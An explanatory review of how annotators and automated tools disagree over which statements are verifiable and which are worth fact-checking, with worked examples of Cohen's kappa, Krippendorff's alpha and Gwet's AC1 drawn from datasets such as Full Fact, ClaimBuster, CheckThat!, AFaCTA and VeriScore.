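# Annotator Disagreement About Which Factual Claims Matter

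## What makes a factual claim matter, and how is agreement about it measured?

Annotators are people, or sometimes models, who label statements. They disagree about a factual claim when they label the same statement differently under the same instructions. Disagreement is a particular problem when they judge whether a statement can be checked and whether it is important enough to check. Researchers need both judgments to build software that finds claims for fact-checkers and, more recently, to score the accuracy of AI systems' answers.

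Consider an imaginary political speech:

> Friends, what a crowd tonight! I woke up at seven worrying about our hospitals. The health ministry has its offices in the capital. One in four patients now waits more than six weeks to see a doctor. This country deserves better.

A claim is a statement about the world that could be true or false. The greeting asserts nothing, so it is not a claim. The sentence about waking up is a claim, but no public record could settle it. The ministry's location is easy to verify on a map, but few people would want to check it. The claim about waiting times is check-worthy because hospitals keep statistics on them and the answer matters to voters. The last sentence is an opinion, so it is not a claim.

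Real annotators sorted sentences from US presidential debates in much this way for the ClaimBuster dataset. Majer and Šnajder (2024) quote three of the labeled sentences in *Claim Check-Worthiness Detection*. "I would do the opposite in every respect" was labeled non-factual, "I have met with the heads of government bilaterally as well as multilaterally" was labeled factual but unimportant, and "Fifty percent of small business income taxes are paid by small businesses" was labeled check-worthy. The "unimportant" label is easy to contest, because in an election fought over foreign experience, many voters would want to know whether those meetings took place.

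### Three questions about a claim

A claim is *verifiable* if publicly available evidence could settle it. In *Towards Automated Factchecking*, Konstantinovskiy, Price and colleagues (2018) built a labelling scheme around verifiability with the British fact-checking charity Full Fact. They deliberately left out importance because it is an editorial judgment that keeps changing. For example, claims about the EU mattered far more in Britain after the 2016 referendum than before it. Verifiability is more objective than importance, but judging it can still require knowledge that the sentence does not supply. In *ContextClaim*, Li, Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga (2026) give the example "Phineas and Ferb would have made the vaccine by now", which looks specific unless the reader knows that Phineas and Ferb are fictional characters.

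A verifiable claim is *check-worthy* if it deserves the effort of checking, usually because the public has an interest in its truth. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) gives a figure for how many Americans had COVID-19 in January as an example, and "water is wet" as a claim not worth checking. Judgments of check-worthiness vary between people and over time. The survey notes that false claims about COVID-19 did more damage in 2021 than false claims about the Spanish flu, and that social groups differed over how much countering them mattered. In *Checkworthiness in Automatic Claim Detection Models*, Allein and Moens (2020) looked for a definition shared by fact-checking organisations and found none. They doubt that such a subjective concept is a suitable filter.

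When a claim is part of an answer to someone's question, its *importance to the question* is how much it helps answer what the user wanted to know. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, use the example of asking how many planets the solar system has. A long answer can list correct facts about the planets and still wrongly say there are nine. To separate central claims from peripheral ones, they have a language model label each claim as vital, okay or less important for the user's query.

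*Beyond Precision* (2026) divides importance into relevance to the query and salience, meaning how central a fact is to the topic. A language model rates each fact separately on the two, from 1 to 5, and a weighted sum of the ratings gives the importance score. If the question is which tribe Geronimo belonged to, his resistance to the US and Mexican armies would presumably rate high on salience and low on relevance. How much that fact counts then depends on the weights, which the evaluator chooses.

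The three judgments can differ for the same claim. The claim that there are eight planets is vital to answering how many planets there are, but a newspaper wouldn't spend time checking it. An answer about a clinic's opening hours might mention in passing that the tetanus vaccine causes infertility. That claim doesn't help answer the question, but it is well worth checking.

Dataset builders still often merge these judgments. ClaimBuster's three labels put factuality and public interest on a single scale. Majer and Šnajder describe a dataset of COVID-19 news in which a claim effectively counted as check-worthy if it fell under one of four topics, and another in which annotators looked for the kind of environmental claims companies use in marketing. When one annotator labels a ClaimBuster sentence "non-factual" and another labels it "check-worthy", they may disagree about whether it states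 a fact or about whether it interests the public.

### Where the selection happens

Guo and colleagues divide automated fact-checking into claim detection, evidence retrieval and verification, which produces a verdict and a justification. Claim detection includes selecting which claims to check, which is necessary because a professional can take several hours or days to check a single claim. A claim that isn't selected is never checked against evidence, so the verdicts don't show which claims were wrongly left out. Full Fact's staff worried about missing claims in this way, and Konstantinovskiy and colleagues chose their definition of a claim partly so that the software would miss few of them.

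*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes the usual way of scoring a long AI answer. A language model splits each sentence into atomic claims, short statements that hold one fact each. A search module fetches evidence for each claim, and a verifier model labels the claim by comparing it with that evidence. Combining the labels gives a judgment on the whole answer, often the share of claims that the evidence supports.

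After a text is split into claims, and before those claims are verified, someone has to decide which ones count. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) compares how three widely used scoring tools make this choice. FActScore, designed for biographies, extracts atomic facts without asking whether each is verifiable. SAFE adds a step that checks relevance. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, and its developers object that SAFE's relevance step discards many verifiable claims. Full Fact left judgments of importance to its editors, but these tools build the choice between verifiability and importance into their software.

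Developers also use judgments of this kind to train and supervise AI systems. They train a reward model on human judgments to score AI outputs, then use its scores to train another model. An oversight label is a person's or model's judgment of whether an AI output contains a problem and how serious the problem is.

### From several opinions to one label

Most software of this sort learns from one label per sentence, so researchers combine the annotators' labels, usually by majority vote or discussion, into a gold label, which they treat as correct.

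At Full Fact, 80 volunteers produced 28,100 labels for 6,304 sentences from political television, with up to five people labelling each sentence. Konstantinovskiy and colleagues kept a sentence if at least three people had labelled it and more than half of them agreed, because requiring unanimity would have discarded too much data. This left 4,777 sentences. The other 1,527, almost a quarter, had too few labels or no majority. A kept sentence received the same gold label whether the vote was three to two or five to zero.

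The other common way to resolve disagreements is discussion. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which tracks AI harms through social media commentary, two annotators worked separately and then settled their differences by consensus. Discussion can correct careless mistakes, but the agreed label can also reflect who argued harder.

ClaimBuster's builders also selected the annotators. They scored each participant by agreement with three experts, and trained and evaluated only on sentences that two top-scoring participants labeled the same way. Allein and Moens object that the labels may therefore reflect what interests three experts, while the definition refers to what interests the general public. The objection seems right, and it applies wherever researchers judge annotators by their agreement with a chosen few.

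### Cohen's kappa and the effect of skew

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items that get the same label from both annotators. This raw agreement is misleading when one label is common, because two people who label at random, but favour the same label, will often coincide. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the raw agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a fraction of the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. It is 1 when the annotators always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

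Suppose two annotators each mark 20 of 100 claims as worth checking, and 12 claims are in both sets. Each has then marked 8 claims that the other did not, and neither has marked the remaining 72. They agree on 12 + 72 = 84 claims, so raw agreement is 84%. By chance, both would mark a claim with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 and neither would mark it with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so the agreement expected by chance is 68%. Kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.50.

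Now suppose that the annotators find nearly everything worth checking. Each marks 95 of the 100, and 91 coincide.

| | Few claims marked | Nearly all claims marked |
|---|---|---|
| Each annotator marks | 20 | 95 |
| Both mark | 12 | 91 |
| Exactly one marks | 16 | 8 |
| Neither marks | 72 | 1 |
| Raw agreement | 84% | 92% |
| Chance agreement | 68% | 90.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.50 | about 0.16 |

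Raw agreement has risen while kappa has fallen sharply, a pattern statisticians call the kappa paradox. In the second column, nine claims lack a mark from at least one annotator, and only one of the nine lacks a mark from both. The two annotators agree that most claims deserve checking but hardly agree at all on the exceptions. If the labels are meant to sort claims, users need to know which claims are exceptions, so it would be hasty to dismiss the low kappa as an artefact.

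Kappa can be close to zero even when raw agreement is high. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017), three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials. On one feature raw agreement was 84%, the same as in the first column above, but kappa was 0.04 because nearly all the trials belonged to one category. In parts of *Move Fast and Mend Things*, one annotator gave every item the same label, and kappa was exactly 0.000. If one annotator always answers yes, raw agreement and chance agreement both equal the other annotator's rate of yes, so the numerator of kappa, which is the difference between them, is zero.

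Zec and colleagues recommend a different coefficient, Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and, with two labels, never puts it above one half. For the two columns of the table, AC1 is 0.76 and 0.91, so the order reverses. They do not dwell on a drawback, which is that AC1 can be well above zero even when observers agree only by chance. In *Assessing agreement using Cohen’s kappa*, Bland imagines two observers who each answer yes 20 times in 100, with no relation between their answers. They agree on 68% of cases and their kappa is 0, as it should be, but their AC1 is 0.53. Reporting raw agreement, kappa and AC1 together, as in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, looks safer than relying on any one of them.

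Cohen's kappa covers two annotators who both label every item. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger groups. It averages the share of annotator pairs that agree on each item, and estimates chance agreement from how often the whole group used each label. Every item needs the same number of labels, but they can come from different people. Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It allows missing labels, and it can count small differences between ratings as less disagreement than large ones, which is useful when annotators rate check-worthiness on a graded scale.

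### Why the numbers do not form a league table

Comparing published agreement coefficients cannot establish that one task is harder than another, because the datasets differ in many other ways. Majer and Šnajder list a Cohen's kappa of 0.69 for verifiable claims in political speeches, an alpha of 0.47 for environmental claims and a Krippendorff coefficient of 0.405 for COVID-19 news. They read the lower figures as a sign of how complex check-worthiness is, which may be true but doesn't follow from these figures alone.

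The number of labels is one such difference. Konstantinovskiy and colleagues computed alpha three times from the same volunteers' annotations. It was 0.46 with all seven categories of their scheme, 0.53 when these were merged into "claim" and "not a claim", and 0.70 with a narrower merging that counted only statements of quantity as claims and omitted predictions and personal experience. According to *Measurement in Health and Disease*, merging categories tends to raise kappa when they are neighbouring steps of an ordered scale, but to lower it when the wrong answers are unrelated to the true category.

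Skewed labels lower kappa even when annotators are equally accurate. In Bland's formula for two observers who are each right with a fixed probability, a probability of 90% gives a kappa of 0.64 when half the items are truly "yes" and 0.25 when only 5% are. A team that oversamples likely claims will therefore report a higher kappa than an equally skilled team that labels whole speeches.

Measured agreement also depends on who the annotators are and which items are counted. Full Fact recruited its volunteers through its own newsletter, so they were already keen on fact-checking. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) reports that novices vary more and that training with feedback makes them more consistent, but also warns that experts of similar background may agree because they share a bias. If researchers drop contested sentences before computing agreement, the coefficient describes only the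 easier part of the material. A coefficient also gives a careless click the same weight as a considered disagreement over what the public needs to know. More generally, James argues that high agreement shows that annotators are consistent, not that they are measuring the right thing, and that low agreement may reflect real ambiguity in the material.

The adjectives that usually accompany these figures add little. They come from *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (1977). Landis and Koch called 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" to help them discuss one example, two neurologists diagnosing multiple sclerosis, and described the divisions as "clearly arbitrary". Bland prefers a list that replaces "substantial" with "good" and "slight" with "poor". Majer and Šnajder call the 0.405 for COVID-19 news moderate, though it falls between "fair", which stops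 at 0.40, and "moderate", which starts at 0.41.

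## Do annotators agree on which statements can be checked?

Annotators agree moderately well on which statements can be checked. They agree more when they have practised together and have a definition that covers the awkward cases. Most of the remaining disagreement is about vague statements and sentences that make several claims at once.

### Full Fact's seven categories

During the 2015 British election, Full Fact defined a claim as "an assertion about the world that can be checked" and told its media-monitoring volunteers to ask a fact-checker when in doubt. This definition proved inadequate as the charity collected more claims. In its first trial with outside volunteers, they accepted or rejected each sentence using guidance that described claims as explicit, implicit or trivial. Konstantinovskiy and colleagues dropped those descriptions because they forced volunteers into political judgments.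 For example, "The NHS is there for everyone" could be read as a trivial remark or as an explicit claim about the law. Konstantinovskiy and colleagues left out importance for a similar reason.

In the final scheme, volunteers chose one of seven categories for each sentence. The researchers expected this to leave less room for personal bias than asking directly whether a sentence was a claim. Afterwards, they tried two ways of merging the categories into "claim" and "non-claim".

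| Category | Example | Share of sentences | First merging (alpha 0.70) | Second merging (alpha 0.53) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not a claim | "What do you think?" | 55% | non-claim | non-claim |
| Other type of claim | "He has advocated for a junk food tax." | 23% | non-claim | non-claim |
| Quantity, past or present | "Free schools are outperforming state schools." | 10% | claim | claim |
| Prediction | "The IFS says that school funding will have fallen by 5% by 2019." | 4% | left out | claim |
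| Personal experience | "I can't save for a deposit." | 3% | left out | non-claim |
| Correlation or causation | "Tetanus vaccine causes infertility." | 3% | non-claim | claim |
| Current laws or rules | How many children one adult may care for in the UK | 2% | non-claim | claim |

The shares cover the 4,080 of 6,304 sentences on which a majority chose the same category. All the sentences came from the subtitles of 14 episodes of political television, and volunteers could see the two sentences before each one. Before any merging, alpha was 0.46.

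The first merging gives a much higher alpha partly because it leaves out most of the disagreements. The researchers' counts of disagreements between pairs of categories add up to 1,718. Only 189 of these are between the quantity category and one of the four categories that the first merging treats as non-claims. In the second merging, 752 are between a claim category and a non-claim category. Konstantinovskiy and colleagues chose the second merging despite its lower alpha because software trained on the first would have missed too many claims, including the one about the tetanus vaccine.

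The largest group of disagreements, 668 cases, was between "other type of claim" and "not a claim". Both ways of merging the categories put these two together, so neither binary alpha reflects the confusion. The researchers treated "other" claims as non-claims because volunteers disagreed about them and because Full Fact seldom writes about voting records, quotations or opinion polls. The second reason brings in importance as well as checkability. A politician's support for a junk food tax is easy to check, but it became a non-claim partly because fact-checkers rarely cover such statements. The 0.53 therefore measures agreement on whether a sentence makes one of the kinds of claim that Full Fact usually checks, which is narrower than whether anyone could check it.

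### Requiring a claim to be specific

*AFaCTA* (Ni, Shi and colleagues, 2024) uses a narrower definition, under which a statement is verifiable only if it is specific enough to guide a fact-checker to the evidence. "Birmingham is small in population size, compared to London" meets this definition, but "Birmingham is small" does not. "Birmingham is small, compared to London" falls in between, because it doesn't specify whether to compare population or area.

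Ni and colleagues had annotators answer yes, maybe or no, and anyone who chose "maybe" then had to say whether they leaned towards yes or no. The follow-up was phrased partly as whether the statement "needs factchecking of any degree". That wording is odd because the researchers set out to exclude check-worthiness, and an annotator could reasonably answer that a vague but harmless statement doesn't need checking.

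Two experts, both PhD students, labelled 816 sentences from US governors' speeches and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.69. On 140 tweets about COVID-19, expert agreement was 0.58. The experts' first labels matched the ones they settled on after discussion about equally often in both sets, on average 92.8% of the time for speeches and 92.9% for tweets. If discussion changed only the labels on which they had differed, they had disagreed on about one item in seven in each set. The lower kappa for tweets therefore doesn't show that tweets are harder to judge, since kappa falls when one label is much more common than the other, and 81% of the tweets contained a factual claim, against 64% of the speech sentences.

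Ni and colleagues then compared the experts with two language models, the June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. They had each model judge every sentence in three ways: by answering directly, by extracting the factual part and reasoning about it step by step, and by arguing both sides before choosing one. A majority vote decided the label.

| Speech sentences | GPT-4 accuracy | Experts' average accuracy | Kappa, GPT-4 with experts | Kappa between experts |
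|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 86.3% | 92.8% | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4's answers all agreed (49%) | 98.5% | 94.9% | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4's answers differed (51%) | 74.6% | 90.8% | 0.42 | 0.63 |

GPT-4 did better than an individual expert on the half of the sentences where its answers were consistent, and much worse on the other half. The experts also agreed somewhat less on that other half, which suggests that some of those sentences are hard for anyone. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 are old models, so their accuracy tells us little about current ones. When GPT-3.5's answers were consistent but wrong, it had nearly always missed a factual claim, often because it required more specific detail than the experts did. In effect, it applied the same definition with a stricter threshold, which a human annotator can easily do too.

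### Selecting claims from AI answers

Answers written by AI systems mix facts with advice, speculation and encouragement. *VeriScore* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) scores only the verifiable claims in an answer. It defines a verifiable claim as a description of a single event or state, with enough detail, such as time and place, to identify it. The model that extracts the claims is told to leave out opinions, advice, hypotheticals, stories and personal experience. SAFE, the older tool used for comparison, extracts "I am 1000% better" and "My grandpa assembled a TV" as claims to check. VeriScore separates factual writing from fiction, finding about two claims per sentence in biographies and only three per hundred sentences in invented stories.

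Song and colleagues showed three annotators two lists of claims from the same text, each made by a different tool, and asked them to choose the list that better covered the verifiable content. All three made the same choice for 99 of 120 texts, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.77. They preferred SAFE's list in only 26 of 360 judgments, so the choice was usually easy. The study did not measure whether people agree on which individual claims are verifiable, because two people can prefer the same list and still disagree about several claims on it.

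A claim can also look checkable when the evidence is hard to find. Annotators compared 320 of VeriScore's claims with search results and found 42% inconclusive. Song and colleagues examined 15 of these further. Two were too vague to check, such as a claim about an unnamed group of archaeologists finding Roman weapons on "a sweltering summer afternoon". The full text of a web page confirmed one. Further searching on the other 12 found only one weak contradiction. If a claim is verifiable only when public evidence could settle it, some of these probably don't qualify, but an annotator can't tell that from the sentence alone.

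Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, directly measured human agreement on which sentences contain verifiable facts while evaluating Claimify, their software for extracting claims. Three annotators, one of them an author, labelled 6,490 sentences from 396 Microsoft Copilot answers. They marked a sentence if any part of it stated a verifiable fact, regardless of its relevance to the question.

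Agreement rose with practice. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.44 in a first round of nine answers and 0.54 in a second. The annotators discussed their disagreements after each round. Alpha was 0.72 on the remaining 378 answers, which two people labelled independently. This is the most direct evidence here that training helps, though each round used different answers and nine answers is a small sample. The discussions may also have taught the other two annotators the author's interpretation. When they still disagreed with the author, the author's label was used.

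Annotators also recorded their confidence. Both were confident on 82% of the final sentences, and alpha for those was 0.86. A rough calculation, assuming that claims were equally common in both groups of sentences, implies that the annotators disagreed on about four in ten of the rest, close to what random labelling would produce. They evidently knew which sentences were doubtful, but practice hadn't given them a shared way to label those.

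Automated methods disagree even more than human annotators do. Metropolitansky and Larson ran six methods on these answers, all using the same GPT-4o model, so the differences in results come from the methods' instructions and design. VeriScore found a claim in 40% of sentences, Claimify in 58% and SAFE in 99%. The human annotators found a claim in 63% of the sentences used for the comparison, and VeriScore missed about a third of those.

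### Why annotators disagree, and what instructions can fix

Annotators may disagree about sentences that mix opinion with fact. When one governor thanks "my wife of 34 years", one annotator may see only the thanks, while another sees a marriage whose length is on record. Ni and colleagues say to count such a sentence if it states a verifiable fact alongside the opinion, and Metropolitansky and Larson give the same instruction. This settles the easy cases but helps less when the same words express both fact and opinion, as when a governor calls a vaccination plan "an un-American, outrageous breach of our federal law". Ni and colleagues leaned towards opinion because the governor cited no legal provision. An annotator who thinks lawyers can establish a breach of law could fairly choose the opposite label.

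Dataset builders decide by convention whether predictions count as claims, and their conventions conflict. Ni and colleagues count a pledge if it is specific enough, such as "We are finally going to fix the darn roads." *ClaimPT* (Campos, Sequeira and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of Portuguese news articles, does not count predictions as claims. Either rule removes disagreement about whether predictions can count, but under the first, annotators must still decide whether a pledge is specific enough. Ni and colleagues accepted a promise that a state's roads "would be the envy of the nation" but rejected one about "a hand up when people need help".

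Full Fact's separate category for personal experience worked well for statements like "I can't save for a deposit." Volunteers confused it with "not a claim" 114 times, but only 27 times with the four categories that became claims in the second merging. Statements about other people's private lives are harder to classify. In their final labels, Ni and colleagues counted as factual a statement that a woman "is in a healthy marriage and is reconnecting with her children", though few outsiders could confirm it.

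**Missing context.** Annotators can't judge "We got it done" without the preceding sentences, which show that a governor is claiming to have repealed a crime policy. Showing annotators the surrounding text fixes most such cases, and all the teams described above did so to some extent. Some sentences stay ambiguous even in context. If a text says AI has advanced "renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B", it could mean both fields at both companies or one field at each. Claimify discards such a sentence unless the context points to a reading most readers would share.

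The word "unverifiable" can mislead annotators. In *VISTA* (2025), new annotators relabelled turns from existing dialogue datasets and differed from the original labels on 26.4% of them, mostly by choosing "unverifiable" where the original label was "verifiable". Of 52 such turns, 34 contained factual claims that the evidence contradicted or failed to support, and 18 were mainly opinion or expressions of uncertainty. A claim that someone has checked and found false is verifiable. Metropolitansky and Larson avoided this confusion by telling annotators to ignore whether supporting or contradicting evidence exists.

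Clearer instructions have helped least with deciding how specific a statement must be. Ni and colleagues say that their experts disagreed mainly because it was unclear whether some statements could be verified, even though their definition centred on specificity. *AFaCTA* gives clear examples of very specific and very vague statements, but annotators still have to choose a cut-off between them.

When one annotator marks fewer statements as checkable than another, researchers can easily mistake a stricter standard for carelessness. In *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026), annotators decided whether atomic facts described something verifiable in a video, and agreed on 73.7% of them. The researchers attributed the disagreements to differences in sensitivity, with one annotator missing subtle claims, and kept every fact that either annotator had marked. They cite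 higher agreement at a later stage as evidence, but that stage involved a different task. The stricter annotator may have noticed the same facts and judged them too vague to check.

An extra rule can also add disagreement. Campos and colleagues told annotators to skip statements from official sources that journalists treat as reliable, such as the World Health Organization (WHO). The annotators applied this rule inconsistently, so in some articles only one of them marked anything. The rule also has little to do with whether a statement can be checked, since a WHO statement is as checkable as any other.

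### Where one claim ends and the next begins

Two annotators may agree that a sentence is checkable and still divide it into different claims. In *An Annotation Scheme for Factuality and its Application to Parliamentary Proceedings* (Goldin, Wigderson and colleagues, 2025), three linguists labeled the same 100 sentences from the Israeli parliament, claim by claim. All three identified the same set of claims in only 65 sentences. The researchers measured agreement on everything else, including check-worthiness, only on those 65, so their coefficients exclude the other 35. Of the 65 sentences, 56 contained only one claim.

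Annotators of scientific papers did better. In *Towards Full-Text Scholarly Argument Mining using Entity-Anchored Claim Extraction* (2026), alpha for detecting claims was 0.80 on 60 sentences, and annotators found the same number of claims in 93% of the cases they shared. They agreed less on the content of the claims, with an alpha of about 0.65 for subjects and objects and 0.46 for the relation asserted. Disagreements about subjects and objects arose mainly in complex sentences with several claims.

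In news articles, finding claims seems harder than marking the exact words that state them. Campos and colleagues report an F1 score (a measure of the overlap between two annotators' selections) of 0.50 for claims. Counting only text that both annotators had marked raised the score to 0.54, so the inconsistent treatment of official sources explains little of the disagreement. Once both had identified a claim, their F1 score for its exact words was 0.76.

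Two annotators in *FactAppeal* (2025) agreed more closely on factual passages in English-language news, with kappas of 0.70 and 0.79 for the two kinds of passage they marked. Some of the gap probably comes from the scoring. *FactAppeal* compares labels word by word, so a partial overlap gets partial credit, while Campos and colleagues counted a match only when the boundaries fell within four characters of each other. Campos and colleagues also require a claim to be of public interest, and annotators can disagree about that too.

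Instructions could set a convention for dividing sentences, but any stopping point is somewhat arbitrary. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban," which splits naturally into one claim per state. Those claims can be split further into "California has implemented a ban" and eventually "California exists". They left atomicity, or how finely claims are divided, out of their evaluation for this reason and because earlier studies had not found that finer splitting consistently improves fact-checking. An annotator who stops at two claims and one who continues to five may agree about every fact in the sentence and still produce different lists.

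## Do annotators agree on which claims are worth checking?

Annotators agree less about which claims are worth checking than about which can be checked. When researchers have asked the same people both questions, the gap has ranged from slight to very large, and the wording of the question about worth seems to explain much of that variation.

### ClaimBuster's test of public interest

Much later work borrows its labels from ClaimBuster, a set of 23,533 sentences from US presidential debates between 1960 and 2016. *A Benchmark Dataset of Check-worthy Factual Claims* (2020) reports that 101 trained coders labelled them over two years. *Leveraging Commonsense Knowledge on Classifying False News and Determining Checkworthiness of Claims* (2021) explains that a factual claim counts as check-worthy rather than unimportant if the public would be interested in knowing whether it is true.

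Coders applying this test have to guess what other people care about. Two coders with the same interests can still disagree if one pictures undecided voters and the other pictures people who follow politics closely. Neither can record that the public is divided.

ClaimBuster's builders kept the coders who agreed best with three experts, which tended to exclude people who cared about claims the experts found unimportant. They then kept only sentences that two of the remaining coders labelled identically, so any agreement coefficient computed on those sentences must equal 1. Majer and Šnajder note that the builders reported no agreement figure.

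According to *A Context-Aware Approach for Detecting Check-Worthy Claims in Political Debates* (2019), an early version of the ClaimBuster dataset had about 8,000 sentences because its builders had discarded about 60% of the original ones for lack of agreement. Full Fact used a looser rule and lost only a quarter of its sentences. The 60% includes both disputes over whether a sentence states a fact and disputes over whether the fact matters, so it can't be used to estimate either.

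### CheckThat!: from published fact-checks to questionnaires

CheckThat! is a yearly competition at CLEF, a conference on evaluating search and language software. Its organisers publish labelled data and rank the software that teams submit. Every edition from 2018 to 2024 included a task on check-worthiness.

The CheckThat! Lab organisers at first took their labels from journalists. In 2018, they counted a sentence from a US debate or speech as check-worthy if FactCheck.org had checked it, according to *TrClaim-19* (Kartal and Kutlu, 2020). *Overview of the CLEF-2018 CheckThat! Lab on Automatic Identification and Verification* (2018) reports that they also went through the selected sentences by hand, adjusting where claims began and ended and adding repetitions of a claim because fact-checkers comment on only one instance. The labels came from a single organisation's choices, so there was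 no second set of judgements from which to compute agreement.

Check-worthy sentences are much rarer under these labels than under ClaimBuster's. *Too Many Claims to Fact-Check* (Kartal, Kutlu and Guvenen, 2020) reports that between 1.6% and 3.9% of sentences in the 2018 and 2019 data are check-worthy. ClaimBuster's coders marked about 24% of the 22,500 debate sentences that CheckThat! later reused for training. Some of this difference comes from the choice of speeches and from ClaimBuster's filtering. But fact-checkers, unlike coders, have to spend hours checking each sentence they select, so a sentence may go unselected only because nobody had time to check it.

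Kartal and colleagues found that this method produced some inconsistent labels. The sentence "We are up 400,000 jobs" occurs in the files of two Republican primary debates from 2016. It is labelled "not check-worthy" in the January file and "check-worthy" in the March file. This is probably because a fact-checker wrote about only one of the debates and nobody searched for repetitions across files, though the context may have changed by March. In a debate that September, Donald Trump said "I did not support the war in Iraq" and, seven lines later, "I was against the war in Iraq". Only the second is labelled check-worthy. Kartal and colleagues suggest that being against a war implies doing something about it, but this is a slight difference in meaning to justify different labels.

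The researchers also built software to rank sentences by how much they merited checking, and looked at the highest-ranked "mistake" in each of 14 test files. In 11 files it was a factual claim, such as "Unemployment claims have hit a 45-year low", and they thought some of these could fairly count as check-worthy.

From 2020 the organisers also used tweets, starting with 962 in English about COVID-19 and 7,500 in Arabic about trending topics. In later editions, annotators labelled tweets by answering a series of questions, discussed below. Published figures on their agreement are incomplete. In *When Hate Meets Facts*, Ocampo, Caselli and Ceolin (2026) describe a kappa of 0.483 from their own work as comparable to human agreement in the 2021 edition. For the 2022 English tweets, Majer and Šnajder list a Fleiss' kappa of 0.75 for identifying claims and 0.70 for judging whether they were worth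 checking.

*Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 1 on Check-Worthiness Estimation* (Hasanain, Suwaileh and colleagues, 2024) describes where each language's labels came from but gives no agreement coefficient. The Arabic and Dutch labels came from the questionnaire, the Spanish ones from journalists with fact-checking experience, and the English training labels from ClaimBuster. "Check-worthy" therefore meant something different in each source, although the software had to predict the same yes or no. The share of tweets marked check-worthy also varied within Arabic. It was 31% in the training set, 75% in a set for trying out software, and 36% in the final test set, which was about the war in Gaza. Because skewed labels lower kappa, a single coefficient for Arabic would have been hard to interpret.

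### Annotators with and without a definition

The lowest agreement comes from a study that let annotators decide what "check-worthy" meant. Kartal and Kutlu asked seven volunteers and two of the authors whether Turkish tweets contained a check-worthy claim. Three people labelled each of 2,287 tweets, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.23. The same people reached a kappa of 0.61 on whether a tweet was relevant to a given claim, so general carelessness can't explain the low figure. They worked in three groups, whose kappas for check-worthiness ranged from 0.17 to 0.32.

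The study also compared these non-experts with professionals. Kartal and Kutlu had found the tweets by searching for claims that two Turkish fact-checking organisations had already checked. Of the 974 tweets that were about such a claim, a majority of annotators labelled 345 (35%) "not check-worthy", even though they could see the fact-checked claim and knew that experts had checked it. All three annotators considered a claim about rising youth unemployment check-worthy, but not a claim that high-tech products had fallen to 3% of production. The comparison is a little unfair to the annotators, because the experts had chosen the underlying claims and never judged the tweets.

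Narrower criteria went with somewhat higher agreement in Cheema, Hakimov and colleagues (2022), in *MM-Claims*, who worked with tweets that included images. Annotators first decided whether a tweet made a verifiable claim. If it did, they said whether the claim was harmful, up to date, urgent or breaking news, and whether the image had anything to do with it. The researchers then computed Krippendorff's alpha for three sets of labels:

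| Labels | Students | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Claim or no claim | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| No claim, claim that isn't check-worthy, check-worthy claim | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| No claim, claim unrelated to the image, claim related to the image | 0.42 | 0.52 |

The fall from 0.53 to 0.39 seems to come from asking about worth, but some of it may come from having three labels instead of two. Merging categories also changed the coefficients for Full Fact's volunteers a good deal. The question about images also adds a third label but involves no judgment of worth, and alpha falls almost as far. The researchers agreed more than the students on all three questions, but the two groups labelled different tweets, and the researchers' expertise was in computer vision.

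Trained annotators using ClaimBuster's three labels have agreed more. In the parliamentary study by Goldin and colleagues, the three linguists also labelled each claim as worth checking, not worth checking or not factual. The average kappa between pairs was 0.58. All three chose the same label for 57% of sentences, and at least two agreed on every sentence. These figures leave out the third of the sample in which the linguists had identified different claims, and those sentences were probably harder to label too.

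Ocampo and colleagues had three experts label 1,615 claims from hateful and non-hateful messages on a white supremacist forum. Alpha was 0.54, and all three agreed on 52% of the claims. Merging "non-factual" with "unimportant" raised alpha only to 0.57, which suggests that most of the disagreement was about what counts as check-worthy. The definition of check-worthy may have contributed, because it includes hoaxes without evidence and provably false claims that are timely and trending. An annotator who recognises these falsehoods will therefore mark more claims as check-worthy than one who doesn't, even if both have the same idea of what the public needs to know.

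### The same annotators on both questions

The cleanest comparison has the same people judge both whether a text can be checked and whether it should be. Alam, Dalvi and colleagues (2020) did this in *Fighting the COVID-19 Infodemic in Social Media*, in a pilot with 504 English and 218 Arabic tweets. Two to five annotators per batch independently answered up to seven questions about each tweet, then met to discuss disagreements. The whole team of authors settled any that remained.

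| Question | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|
| Does the tweet contain a verifiable factual claim? | over 0.9 |
| Should a professional fact-checker verify it? | 0.8 |
| Does it appear to contain false information? | about 0.4 to 0.5 |
| Is it of interest to the general public? | about 0.4 to 0.5 |
| Is it harmful to society, people, companies or products? | about 0.4 to 0.5 |
| Should a government body pay attention to it? | about 0.4 to 0.5 |
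| Is it harmful to society, and why? | about 0.5 |

Annotators agree less about whether a claim is worth checking than about whether it is verifiable, but the size of the gap depends on which question is used to measure worth. The kappa for public interest, which is ClaimBuster's test, is about half the kappa for verifiability. The kappa for the question about professional fact-checkers is close to that for verifiability. This is strange, because the instructions told annotators to base that answer on apparent falsehood, public interest and harm, and they agreed much less about all three.

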